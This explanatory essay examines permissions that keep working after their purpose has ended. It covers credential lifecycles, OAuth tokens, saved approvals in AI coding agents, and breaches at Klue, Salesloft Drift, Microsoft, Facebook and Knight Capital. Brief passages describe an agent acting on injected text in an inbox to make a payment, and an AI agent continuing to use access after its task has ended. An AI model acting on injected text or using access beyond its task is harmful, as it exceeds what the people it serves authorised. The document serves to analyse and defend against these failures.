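# Permissions used after their reason has ended: documented cases in software and AI agents

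## What it means for a permission to outlive its reason

A lapsed permission is one that a computer system still accepts although the reason for giving it has ended. People and organisations give permissions to staff, contractors, programs and, more recently, AI agents, nearly always for a particular purpose. Ending the permission is a separate step that often nobody takes when the purpose ends.

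In a hypothetical case, a company hires a contractor for two weeks to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. On the first day, an administrator creates a key, a long random string that lets anyone who has it read and write the customer tables, and sends it to the contractor. The contractor finishes on time. In week ten, someone uses the key, and it still gives them read and write access to the tables.

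A *grant* gives another party permission to do certain things with certain resources. In that story, the company is the *grantor* and the contractor is the *holder*, though a holder can also be a program or an AI agent. The grant's *scope* is the actions and resources it covers, here reading and writing the customer tables. The key is a *credential*, a password, key or token that proves to a system that its bearer may act. The *reason* for the grant is the two-week migration. A grant can end through *revocation*, when someone deliberately ends it, or through *expiry*, when it ends by itself at a set time. The administrator set no expiry and nobody revoked the key, so from the end of week two it was a lapsed permission.

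The permission had lapsed by week ten, so it does not matter yet who used the key then. It may have been the contractor, rerunning an old query out of curiosity, or a thief who found the key on a discarded laptop.

### What the system checks

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that writers on AI agents still cite, describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. The database works the same way. It compares the key with its list of valid keys, looks up what the key covers and, if the key has an end date, checks whether that date has passed. The administrator and the contractor knew about the migration, but the database had no record of it and no means of detecting that it was over.

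The contractor's key works like an API key. An API (application programming interface) lets one program call another, and an API key is a fixed secret string that the caller sends with the call. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) class such keys as bearer secrets, which means that anyone who has the key can use it. Its scope is coarse, typically an endpoint or a whole account. People revoke keys manually and irregularly. The key cannot specify the purpose of a task, whom the task is for, or how long the key should remain valid.

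OAuth improves on this in part. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that defines it, starts from the older practice of users giving their passwords to outside applications. The application then had far more access than it needed, the user could not limit how long that access lasted, and the only way to cut off one application was to change the password, which cut off all of them. OAuth instead gives the application an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime and lets the application act in another on the user's behalf without the password. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request, and that server issues a token to the printing service. The printing service sends the token to the photo site and receives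 the photos.

At that last step, Hardt requires the photo site to validate the token and check that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies a way for the site to look up whether a token is still "active", which usually means that the authorization server issued it, it has not expired, nobody has revoked it, and it is valid for the resource in question. These conditions don't include whether the prints were already delivered months ago. Such a condition would be hard to add because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a scope such as "files.read" encodes neither the purpose of the task nor an expiry when the task is complete.

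Short lifetimes help less when the server also issues a refresh token, as it may do. The application exchanges this for a new access token whenever the old one expires, and the user need not approve anything again. The application can therefore keep its access for years even if each access token lasts only an hour. Many access tokens are also bearer tokens, which the IETF's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (2012) defines as tokens that any party who has one can use, as is true of API keys.

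The newest kind of permission is the *saved approval*, which involves no secret string. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a database or an email account. The model proposes the calls, and the software around it, the agent framework, runs them and manages pauses, cancellations and retries. Before a risky call, the framework may stop and ask the user. If the user's "yes" is to count for later calls too, the framework has to store it as a saved approval. When the model next proposes a command, the framework compares it with the stored rule and, if they match, runs it without asking. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the rules of eight coding agents in production use, some of which carry approvals over from one session to the next. The agents' rules match on things like a command, a tool's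 name or a setting, not on the reason for the approval.

People sometimes check whether the reason for a permission still holds. One control in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has organisations periodically review whether the rationale for a user's privileges "remains valid" (reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*). Each organisation chooses how often to do this. With a quarterly review, the reason for the contractor's key could end in week two and the key could still work in week ten without anyone having broken a rule.

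NIST also wants temporary accounts to shut off automatically after a preset period. An end date is a decent but rough substitute for the reason. If the contractor had finished in four days, a fourteen-day key would have outlived its reason by ten. If the work had overrun, the key would have expired with half the records moved. Surapani and colleagues describe the same problem for agents, whose tokens can still be live when a task is complete or expire in the middle of it.

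### Four ways a reason ends

The simplest way for a permission's reason to end is for the task to finish. The contractor's task takes two weeks, but an AI agent's need for a permission can end partway through a single job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into a second. At the start, the agent needs only the first file and its tests. For one step, it also needs to read and edit the second file. Once the tests pass, it no longer needs the second file, but a fixed list of allowed files would leave that file open to it until it stops running.

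The holder's role can end while the task continues. If the contractor quits in the first week and a colleague takes over, the company still needs someone to have a key, but no longer the contractor. NIST's control on account management requires organizations to tell account managers when accounts are no longer required, when users leave or transfer, and when a person's system usage or need-to-know changes. Transfers are easy to overlook because the employee still logs in every day and still needs much of the old access.

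A permission can also outlive its reason when the resource or the holder it names changes while the name stays the same. If the company reuses the old database's name for its payroll in week six, a key that is valid for that name now opens the payroll. On the holder's side, Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that someone approved to read a calendar and that later gains access to email, files or payments. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) addresses the more general question of whether an authorization still holds for the system now acting after the model, its memory, the software around it or the phase of the task has changed. Sometimes it plainly does. The same paper notes that cancelling a grant whenever any byte of the agent's state changes would detect every change but also reject many harmless ones. A change counts as the end of a reason only if it removes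 the original justification.

Finally, the grantor can withdraw consent without anyone revoking the access on the system. For example, a manager may tell a contractor to stop, but nobody removes the contractor's access to the database. Even prompt revocation is difficult, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975. If an owner revokes access to a file while someone is using it, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may be badly disruptive. If holders have passed their access on to others, the owner also has to find and revoke those copies.

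The four overlap. When a contract ends, the task and the role usually end too, and the permission lapses at whichever ends first.

### Five questions for a case

Plenty of security incidents involve an old password somewhere. Five questions separate the ones in which a permission outlived its reason from the rest.

1. Was there a grant?
2. What was its reason?
3. Had the reason ended before the use?
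4. Did the system still accept the permission?
5. Was it used?

An incident is a *full case* if the sources answer all five questions in favour of a lapsed permission, and a *partial case* if they answer only some. The contractor's key is a full case because the example is invented and includes all the details needed. Real incident reports tend to answer the fourth question well, because an investigator can see that a login succeeded, but the second poorly, because organisations rarely write down why they created an account. If a company says after a breach that the account belonged to a finished project, that is evidence, but the company has an interest in how the incident is seen. The grantor may also have had a wider reason than the obvious one. Perhaps the company left the key active so that the contractor could fix errors in the moved records. If that is plausible and no source rules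 it out, the third question stays open and the case is partial.

An unanswered question about a case is different from a "no". If the reason for the permission still applied, the incident is a different kind of failure. If the database refused the key, the control worked. If an auditor finds the key in week nine and deletes it before anyone uses it, there was a lapsed permission but no incident.

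Neither harm nor bad intent is on the list. The contractor who reruns an old query out of curiosity meets all five conditions.

### Similar failures with other causes

A scope can be too broad from the start, as when the administrator gives the contractor a key that opens the payroll as well as the customer tables. This violates least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated as the rule that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their wording also covers lapsed permissions, because the privileges a job requires can change over time. The key in the original example complies with the rule at first, but at the end of week two the job no longer requires any privileges, so the whole grant becomes excess even though nobody has altered it.

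Saltzer and Schroeder do not spell out this consequence. Zhang and colleagues, citing them, write that a grant can be minimal when issued and excessive once it outlives the context that justified it. But Saltzer and Schroeder do discuss the "dynamics of use" in their 1975 paper, meaning how people establish and change the record of who may access what. They consider provisions for such change "at least as important as those for static specification of protection intent".

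If someone steals the contractor's key in week one and reads the tables during the migration, the reason for the permission still holds, so the answer to the third question is no. If the theft happens in week ten, after the migration has ended, the thief is using a permission that has outlived its reason. The company would have lost nothing if it had revoked the key on time.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence,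 the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data. Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for each file.

The reason for the licence had not ended here, because the compiler was still collecting statistics and still needed it. The same holds for the version with agents that Surapani and colleagues describe. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a message in the inbox contains text requesting a payment, and a second agent with valid credentials makes the payment while the summary is still in progress.

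The most closely related flaw is the gap between time of check and time of use. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, define it as a program checking some characteristic of an object and then acting as if that characteristic still held when it does not. Their standard example is a Unix program that runs with full administrator rights and should write to a file only if the user could. The program checks whether the user may write to /tmp/X, then opens /tmp/X by name. Between those steps, an attacker deletes the file and makes the name point to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file without having checked whether the user may write to it. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if there is an interval between the steps and they can change what the name refers to during it.

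Zhang and colleagues note the similarity to saved approvals, since in both cases a decision stays in force after the state it was based on has changed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* describes the reuse of an old authorization as a "temporal relative" of the flaw, in which the authorization setting changes rather than the protected resource. Another difference is more relevant to remedies. Bishop and Dilger's program fails because it relies on an earlier check, whereas the database in week ten makes a fresh check when the key is used. The key passes because the database does not check the thing that changed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires checking every access and updating remembered results when authority changes, does not prevent this either, because the system's records show no change in the contractor's authority.

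Saved approvals fall somewhere between the two. The real check was the user's judgement at the prompt, and the stored rule records the result.

### Authorization decay

Recent writers on AI agents have begun to name this failure. Surapani and colleagues use *authorization decay* for authority that was once valid but becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work proceeds: the task is complete, the user has changed the instructions, the object has become more sensitive, or something has corrupted the agent's context. They write that a call that was fine as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. The definition comes from a narrative review and organises the problem but does not measure it. It also covers more than permissions that have outlived their reason. Corrupted context is usually a sign of attack, and the reason for the permission can still hold when it happens.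 Their list of events that should trigger revocation also includes both kinds of case, with finished tasks and cancelled workflows alongside leaked credentials and abnormal call patterns.

Asking users to renew their approval is meant to prevent stale permissions, but asking too often can produce more of them, because people get tired and choose the broad "remember my approval" option.

Santos-Grueiro's *lingering authority* is the narrower idea. It covers a temporary capability that stays open to an agent after the episode that justified it has closed. A machine can test for this by checking that, from the first turn after the closing event, the capability is absent from the set the agent can use. The test works because someone has recorded beforehand which event closes which grant. The contractor's database had no such record, and most agents seem to lack one too. *Always-On Agents* (2026),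 a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that few works address permissions directly, and that the literature has mechanisms for granting and checking them but almost none for revoking them dynamically or letting them expire over time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) observes that a policy can be fully up to date even when the evidence that once justified the agent's degree of authority no longer applies.

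## Credentials left active after a project or contract ended

When a project ends, the people who worked on it stop using its credentials and so have little reason to notice them. An unused key causes no errors and creates no log entries. Copies may survive in an old script or on a laptop, and the system will accept a copy from anyone. In the simplest cases, nobody revokes a credential that is no longer needed, and an outsider later finds and uses it.

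The original holder is not involved in that use and may have forgotten that the credential exists, so it is especially hard to establish why it was granted. The employees who set it up may also have left by the time anyone asks.

### Klue: a token from an abandoned trial

The case that best fits this category is a June 2026 break-in at Klue, a Vancouver company that sells software to help salespeople gather information on competitors. The software draws on records that Klue's customers keep in other services, chiefly Salesforce, which tracks a business's customers and sales, and Gong, which analyses sales conversations. Each customer authorises this access through OAuth, and Klue stores the resulting tokens.

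Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), by chief executive Jason Smith, reports the findings of CrowdStrike, the security firm Klue hired. On 11 June, an intruder used a GitHub personal access token to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' systems. (GitHub hosts source code, and a personal access token stands in for a developer's password there.) The new code collected the customers' OAuth tokens, including refresh tokens. On 12 June, Salesforce told Klue about suspicious activity from that service. The same morning, Klue shut down the affected part, disabled the GitHub credentials and replaced the OAuth ones. CrowdStrike could not determine how the intruder got the GitHub token.

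Smith's summary does not explain why the token existed. The best evidence comes from Huntress (2026), a security company that was a Klue customer and lost data in the attack. Huntress says Klue created the "long-disused but still active credential" to prototype an integration with another product, and later abandoned the integration. Huntress presumably learned this from Klue, because Huntress's own logs could not have shown the history of a credential inside Klue.

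Klue's first disclosure, quoted in Nudge Security's *Klue breach exposes Salesforce data across the SaaS supply chain* (2026), mentions only "a compromised legacy credential associated with an integration service". According to BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*, the credential reportedly dated from a limited pilot in 2022. ISMS.online's *Klueless* (2026) attributes that date to Klue executives and adds that Klue issued the credential to an unnamed third party and that nobody revoked it when the pilot ended.

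Huntress and ISMS.online differ on who held the token. Huntress's wording suggests that Klue made it for its own developers, while ISMS.online says an outside company received it. If an outside company did have it, copies may have spent four years on machines that Klue did not control, which would make the theft easier to explain. In both accounts, the token belonged to a trial and still worked after the trial ended.

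Klue is therefore a full case, though the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. CrowdStrike's investigation establishes that GitHub accepted the token and that the intruder used it. The evidence for why the token existed, and that this reason had ended, is Klue's own account, as relayed by a customer and the trade press. Neither Huntress nor ISMS.online says when the trial stopped, but Huntress's term "long-disused" indicates that it ended well before June 2026. Klue also had no obvious motive to invent a detail that makes it look careless.

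Customers who still used Klue wanted it to read their sales records, so the reason for their OAuth tokens had not ended. The intruder reached a large number of these tokens through one old token that was no longer needed. The old token allowed changes to Klue's code, which could read the stored OAuth tokens, and those gave access to the customers' accounts.

Huntress found the intruder's queries in its Salesforce logs, nearly 900 of them from the same kind of Python script, and concluded that the intruder had exported everything the connection could read. The stolen data included names, work email addresses, price quotes and salespeople's notes, but no passwords or payment card data. It also included a file from a Stripe payments integration that Huntress had installed but never used. The file held little beyond creation and modification dates. On 16 June, Huntress staff began to receive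 emails giving them 48 hours to make contact. An extortion group that calls itself Icarus published the data on 22 June.

Klue has hundreds of customers. About two dozen had confirmed losses when SecurityWeek published *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked*, which also gives an alleged total of 195. That total is hard to check because Klue had not said how many customers the attack affected. Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) on 17 June that it had disabled the connection to Klue's app altogether.

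Klue has since blocked personal access tokens across its GitHub organisation and moved its automated workflows to alternatives, including short-lived credentials. The old token still worked years after the trial, so it evidently had either no expiry date or one set years ahead.

### SpyCloud: a former customer's token

Ten months earlier, attackers had raided Salesforce customers in much the same way through another supplier, the sales software company Salesloft. In 2024, Salesloft had acquired Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to potential buyers on a company's website. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and created guest accounts and workflows. In August, they reached Drift's cloud environment and stole the refresh tokens that customers had issued to let Drift connect to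 their systems.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August, a group that Google tracks as UNC6395 used the tokens to query the Salesforce records of one company after another. The group counted the accounts, users and support cases, exported the data in bulk, and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that might give access to other systems. It also deleted the records of its query jobs, but the underlying logs survived. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token. Google later found that the group had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

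Their report does not give the number of victims, but in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Larsen put it at "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce said a "small number of customers" were affected. Nobody has firmly identified the attackers. A Telegram channel repeatedly claimed responsibility without giving details, and Larsen told Krebs on Security (2025) that there was no compelling evidence tying the hack to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, or to any other known group.

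Most of those 700 organisations do not belong in a list of lapsed permissions. A company that was using Drift in August 2025 still needed the token when thieves stole it. Dynatrace, a software company affected by the theft, later learned that Salesforce had restored its connections, which would make little sense if they were no longer needed.

SpyCloud, which collects data that criminals have stolen and warns the owners, seems to be an exception. It writes in *Salesloft Drift Incident* that it "was previously a customer of Salesloft & Drift". It also says it cut off the token's access when it heard about the attack, and believes the intruders reached standard customer-relationship fields in its Salesforce account. Together, these statements describe a company that had stopped using a product whose token could still open its records.

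The evidence is weakest on when SpyCloud's contract ended, because SpyCloud wrote only "previously" and gave no date. It published the statement after the attack, so it could conceivably have dropped Drift between the two. That reading is a little strained, because the sentence appears among background facts, next to the 2024 acquisition, and a company that had just dismissed a supplier over a breach would probably have announced it. SpyCloud also reports searching all its systems for remaining Salesloft or Drift integrations, as a former customer would need to do. If the contract ended before the attack, which is the natural reading, this is a full case, but that verdict depends on one sentence from SpyCloud itself.

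SpyCloud may not be the only former customer affected. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, an online tracker, summarises disclosures from 31 companies but doesn't identify any of them as a former customer, not even SpyCloud. It therefore can't show whether SpyCloud was the only one, and the number of former customers among the 700 remains unknown.

Klue could have revoked the trial token in its own GitHub account, and SpyCloud could have revoked Drift's access in its own Salesforce account. Unlike Klue's, SpyCloud's token was stolen from a supplier it no longer dealt with. Access can continue after a customer cancels a subscription and stops paying, unless someone at either company revokes it.

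### Gainsight: old tokens without a clear end

In November 2025, Salesforce detected unusual activity through applications made by Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep their customers, and cut them off. Gainsight's technology chief said the tokens involved dated from about August 2023. The attackers gave a different account, saying they had got into Gainsight with material stolen in the Drift campaign, as Gainsight had been a Drift customer.

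The accounts could both be true, because someone could steal a token in 2025 that dates from 2023, but they point to different failures. If the attackers were right, the Gainsight incident began with a theft three months earlier, and the question is whether Gainsight had replaced every credential that the theft exposed. A failure to do so would resemble Cloudflare's incomplete credential rotation after an earlier breach at one of its suppliers. If the tokens were instead left over from 2023, the question is why they still worked.

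Neither account establishes whether the reason for the tokens had ended. A two-year-old token may still be needed, because a customer who connects Gainsight to Salesforce expects the connection to last as long as the subscription. The tokens' age would be evidence of a lapse if they belonged to former customers or to an integration that Gainsight had since replaced. Without evidence of either, Gainsight is a partial case, with the third question open, and a poor example of permissions outliving their reason.

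### Microsoft: a signing key and a test application

Two intrusions at Microsoft involved credentials that the company had kept inside its own systems. The first was a signing key. When a user logs in, Microsoft's servers issue a token and sign it with a secret key, and other servers accept the token if the signature is valid. A signing key is more powerful than a password or a token because anyone who steals it can forge a login for any user whose tokens it can sign.

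In 2016, Microsoft created a signing key for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com mailboxes. In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used it to forge tokens and read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major security incidents, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, then stopped after an outage linked to that process. The 2016 key was therefore still valid in 2023. Neither the Board nor Microsoft could determine how the hackers had obtained it.

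Part of this case fits the definition well. Microsoft called the key "inactive", which suggests that it no longer used the key to sign anything, but its servers still accepted the key's signatures. If the purpose of a signing key is to sign new logins, this key kept its permission after that purpose had ended.

The damage also depended on a second flaw. The key was meant for consumer accounts, and it worked on government and business mailboxes only because Microsoft's email system failed to check which kind of key had signed a token. The case is therefore only a partial example of a permission outlasting its reason, since the key's scope had never included the access the hackers used against the State Department.

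The other intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, began with an old test account. Hackers working for the Russian state tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts, keeping the number of attempts low to avoid detection. In late November 2023 they got into an account in what Microsoft called a "legacy" test environment, separate from its live systems. The account had no second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. From there the hackers took control of an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They used it to create more applications and give them access to employees' mailboxes, including those of senior executives.

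The words "legacy" and "test" suggest that testing had finished long before, but Microsoft's account does not give the date of the last test, and companies sometimes keep old test environments running for years because a product still depends on them. The hackers used a permission that the system still accepted, but we can only infer why it was granted and whether that reason had ended. It is also hard to see why a test application should have had such wide access to live corporate systems, even during the tests. If it never needed that access, the main failure was that its permissions were too broad from the start, and the application's age made this easier to overlook.

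### Vercel and Context.ai: a discontinued product

A breach that Vercel disclosed in April 2026 is the hardest case to classify, though many accounts present it as easy. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, said an intruder had reached its systems through Context.ai, a smaller AI company. A Vercel employee had connected a Context.ai product to their work Google account. The intruder used that connection to get into the account, and from there into some of Vercel's systems.

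Context.ai says the thief took the tokens before the company shut down the product's environment, so the servers were still running and the employee's connection may still have had a purpose. Many accounts add that Context.ai had already discontinued the product, which makes the case sound almost the same as Klue's, where a thief found tokens that still worked after the product was discontinued.

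This weakens the usual version without disproving it, because the third question is about when the credential was used, which can differ from when it was stolen. Suppose a thief copies the contractor's key in week one, while the migration is under way, but first uses it in week ten, after the permission has lapsed. The same could be true of the Vercel employee's token if the intruder used it after the product had closed. If the intruder used it earlier, the case is an ordinary theft of a live credential.

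The word "discontinued" is also too vague to date the end of the employee's reason for the connection. A company may stop selling a product months before it turns off the servers, and existing users may keep using it in the meantime. Or the employee may have tried the product for an afternoon and never opened it again, so that their reason ended long before the company's decision. The relevant date is when this employee last needed the product, and the environment's closing date is at best a stand-in for that.

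Vercel is a partial case. It is reasonably clear that the permission was granted, that the system accepted it and that it was used, but not whether the theft happened before or after Context.ai discontinued the service. Context.ai has an interest in saying the service was still running, since that makes the theft sound less negligent. But its statement is the more specific of the two accounts, and the many articles that repeat the word "discontinued" don't add evidence about the timing.

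### Theft or a failure of delegation

A sceptic could say that none of this concerns delegation. Nobody gave Icarus permission to enter Klue, and the Russian hackers were not Microsoft's testers. They used the credentials they could steal or guess, and would have used current ones too. The Drift campaign supports this view. More than 700 organisations may have lost data, apparently in most cases through tokens in everyday use, and the attackers used the same method whether or not a customer had left. On this view, the lesson is to guard credentials better, and whether the permissions were up to date is a secondary concern.

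Leaving a permission active after its reason has ended lets a thief use a stolen credential, though it doesn't explain how the theft happened, and nothing in Klue's history explains how the intruder got the token. If the grantor had revoked the permission when its reason ended, the stolen token would have been useless, and the grantor would have lost nothing, because nobody needed the permission any more. Revoking a credential that is still needed involves a real trade-off. Klue could not have deleted its customers' OAuth tokens in May 2026 without breaking the product they were paying for, but it could have deleted the trial token on any day after the trial without anyone noticing.

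For Klue, the reply holds for how the intruder got in, with one qualification. Smith's summary attributes the attack to a single GitHub token but says that Klue then disabled "the compromised GitHub PATs", in the plural. If the intruder had other current tokens with the same access, revoking the old one might have delayed them by only a few minutes. The reply also covers less of the harm than it may seem to, because the intruder used the lapsed token to get into Klue, but the customers were exposed through current tokens that Klue had good reason to store.

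It holds more clearly for SpyCloud, on the natural reading of its statement, though on a much smaller scale. Without a working token, the thieves could not have used Drift's connection to read SpyCloud's records, whatever else they had stolen from Drift. The rest of the campaign would have gone ahead unchanged. The figure of 700 organisations is therefore strong evidence of the danger of suppliers that store many customers' tokens, but it reveals almost nothing about lapsed permissions.

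The reply is partly right about the Microsoft signing key. The forged tokens would have failed if Microsoft's servers had stopped accepting the key once it was out of use. But fixing the scope check would also have protected the government mailboxes, so the intrusion into them depended on both the faulty check and the key still being accepted. The reply is plausible for the test application, but it depends on the testing having ended, and Microsoft has not said when it did. The reply can't yet be made in the Gainsight and Vercel cases, because it depends on whether anyone still had a reason for the access when the intruders used it, which is not yet known.

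## Access that the original holder went on using

Sometimes the company, person or program that received a permission keeps using it after the reason for it has ended, as when the contractor in the hypothetical migration reruns an old query in week ten. The sceptic's objection that nobody gave the thief permission does not apply to these cases, because no thief is involved.

Defences against theft do little here. A second login step or an alarm for logins from unfamiliar places would not stop the contractor, because the company gave the contractor the key. The use ends only if the company ends the permission or the contractor decides not to use it.

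An AI agent that keeps working after its task has ended is in the contractor's position. A user gave it access and it connects with its own credentials, so there is no intruder to find. A stolen token is also a poor comparison because a thief knows the access belongs to someone else, while the agent may have nothing in its instructions or memory to indicate that the task is over.

In *knowing use*, the holder knows that it has the permission and that the reason for it has ended. In *unknowing use*, the holder is unaware of one or both of these facts. The five-question test counts both kinds, but a message saying "the project is over, please stop" might prevent unknowing use and would not prevent knowing use.

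### Facebook's partners after instant personalization

In 2010, Facebook began offering selected partners a feature called instant personalization. It let services such as Yelp, Rotten Tomatoes and Microsoft's search engine Bing show people what their Facebook friends had shared publicly. Someone searching Bing for articles about a trip to Europe, for example, might get results based on friends' posts. Facebook closed the feature in 2014, but a 2018 New York Times investigation of its data-sharing deals found that some partners had kept the access. Microsoft had it until 2017 and two other companies until the summer of 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's (2018) summary of the findings.

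Facebook largely conceded the point. In *Let's Clear Up a Few Things About Facebook's Partners*, Papamiltiadis (2018) wrote for the company that "we shouldn't have left the APIs in place" after the shutdown. Papamiltiadis added that the feature involved only public information and that Facebook had no evidence that anyone used or misused the data afterwards.

The first four questions are unusually easy to answer here because the reason for the access was a named product with a closing date, but the fifth is open. "No evidence" of use is weaker than a finding that there was none, and Papamiltiadis does not say whether Facebook had searched its records of partners' requests. This is a partial case because the sources establish only that the partners could have gone on collecting data for years, although many retellings present it as fact that they did.

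In 2014 Netflix launched a feature that let users recommend shows to friends through Facebook's messaging service. The feature needed to send messages, but according to the Times, Facebook also let Netflix read and delete them and see everyone on a thread. Netflix dropped the feature after about a year but still had access to messages in 2017. Netflix told Tom's Hardware that it had never read people's private messages or asked for the ability to (*Facebook Responds to Report Saying It Hid Data Partnerships From Users*, 2018).

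If that is true, Netflix knew that the reason had ended, because it had closed the feature itself, but did not know how much the permission covered. Apple also told ABC News that it was unaware of any special access, according to 6abc's *Facebook gave Netflix, Spotify, Amazon access to user messages, friends' data*. A company that doesn't know it has a permission won't think to give it up, though these companies had an obvious interest in saying they were unaware. Still, Axios judged in *Facebook shared users' data with abandon* (2018) that in many cases it was not clear the partners had even wanted such broad access.

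*As Facebook Raised a Privacy Wall, It Carved an Opening for Tech Giants* (2018), the Times investigation, reports that Facebook, which had granted the access, admitted to mismanaging some partnerships and letting companies keep their access long after they had shut down the features that required it. Papamiltiadis mentions that Facebook already had systems for tracking its APIs and controlling who could use them. Facebook could presumably have looked up which partners still had access, but shutting down the product did not shut down the APIs behind it.

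### The 90-day limit

In 2018, Facebook adopted the kind of rule that instant personalization had lacked. People who log in to other companies' apps with a Facebook account can share details such as a birthdate or email address. Wagner (2020) explains in *Facebook admits another blunder with user data* that, under the new rule, an app would stop receiving updates to those details if the person had not used it for 90 days, and the developer would then have to ask again.

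Papamiltiadis (2020), in *Improving Data Limits for Infrequently Used Apps*, disclosed that some apps had kept receiving data past Facebook's limit, and estimated that this involved about 5,000 developers. The estimate is based on the "last several months" of available data, so it may not cover the whole period since 2018. Facebook fixed the fault the day after finding it.

Papamiltiadis's only explanation is an example in which someone uses a fitness app to invite friends from their hometown to a workout, and Facebook's systems fail to recognise that some of those friends have been inactive for months. Papamiltiadis does not describe the faulty check, but the example suggests that an active user's request could also return updates about inactive friends who had once authorised the same app. If so, the system had a working test for inactivity but did not apply it to everyone whose data it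 was about to send.

Facebook added that it had seen no sign of sharing that was inconsistent with the permissions people gave when they logged in. The data shared may well have been limited to what people had agreed to share, such as their gender and language. But the complaint was that the sharing continued after Facebook had promised to end it.

By Facebook's own definition, access should have ended after ninety days without use. The apps still received data after that, so this is a full case on Facebook's terms. Ninety days is only a proxy for the end of the user's reason, however, since a person who stops opening a fitness app because of a broken ankle may intend to come back. The estimate also counts developers without identifying any app or user, and it does not show that any developer noticed. Apps commonly fetch such updates automatically, so developers probably did not know about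 much of this use.

In April 2020, Facebook also began testing Data Use Checkup, a check that relies on developers (Facebook, 2020). Developers review their apps' permissions once a year and commit to following Facebook's policies. Those who don't do so within 60 days risk losing access. A company like Netflix would at least learn from the review which permissions it had.

### Knight Capital's unused code

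On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

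Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. SMARS split a "parent" order, say to buy 1,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders according to what was available. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept a running count of the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once they had filled the parent order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting step to an earlier point in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the change, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if anything started it, but nothing did for seven years.

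In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one, and no second person checked the work. An order flagged "yes" would therefore run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

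From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began processing orders with the reused flag, and Power Peg sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

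Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old Power Peg code to handle the flagged orders there as well. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It later paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to exchanges (SEC, 2013).

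### Can code hold a grant?

Knight Capital seems to be an extreme example of a permission outliving its reason. Knight let a piece of code trade for a purpose it abandoned in 2003, but left the code able to trade for nine more years. The SEC's wording suggests this reading, since the agency faulted Knight for failing to prevent the activation of code "no longer intended for use" on servers connected to the market.

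Code can hold a grant, as the compiler in Hardy's story did, and the staff could have withdrawn its licence without changing any other program's access. Power Peg had no access of its own to the market. The exchanges accepted orders from Knight, a broker entitled to trade, and Knight sent them through SMARS, which it used every day. Nobody could have revoked Power Peg's access separately, so Knight could only delete the code.

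The answer depends on whether the holder is SMARS or Power Peg. SMARS had a grant, and the reason for it had not ended. Power Peg's reason had ended, but it is doubtful that it had a grant.

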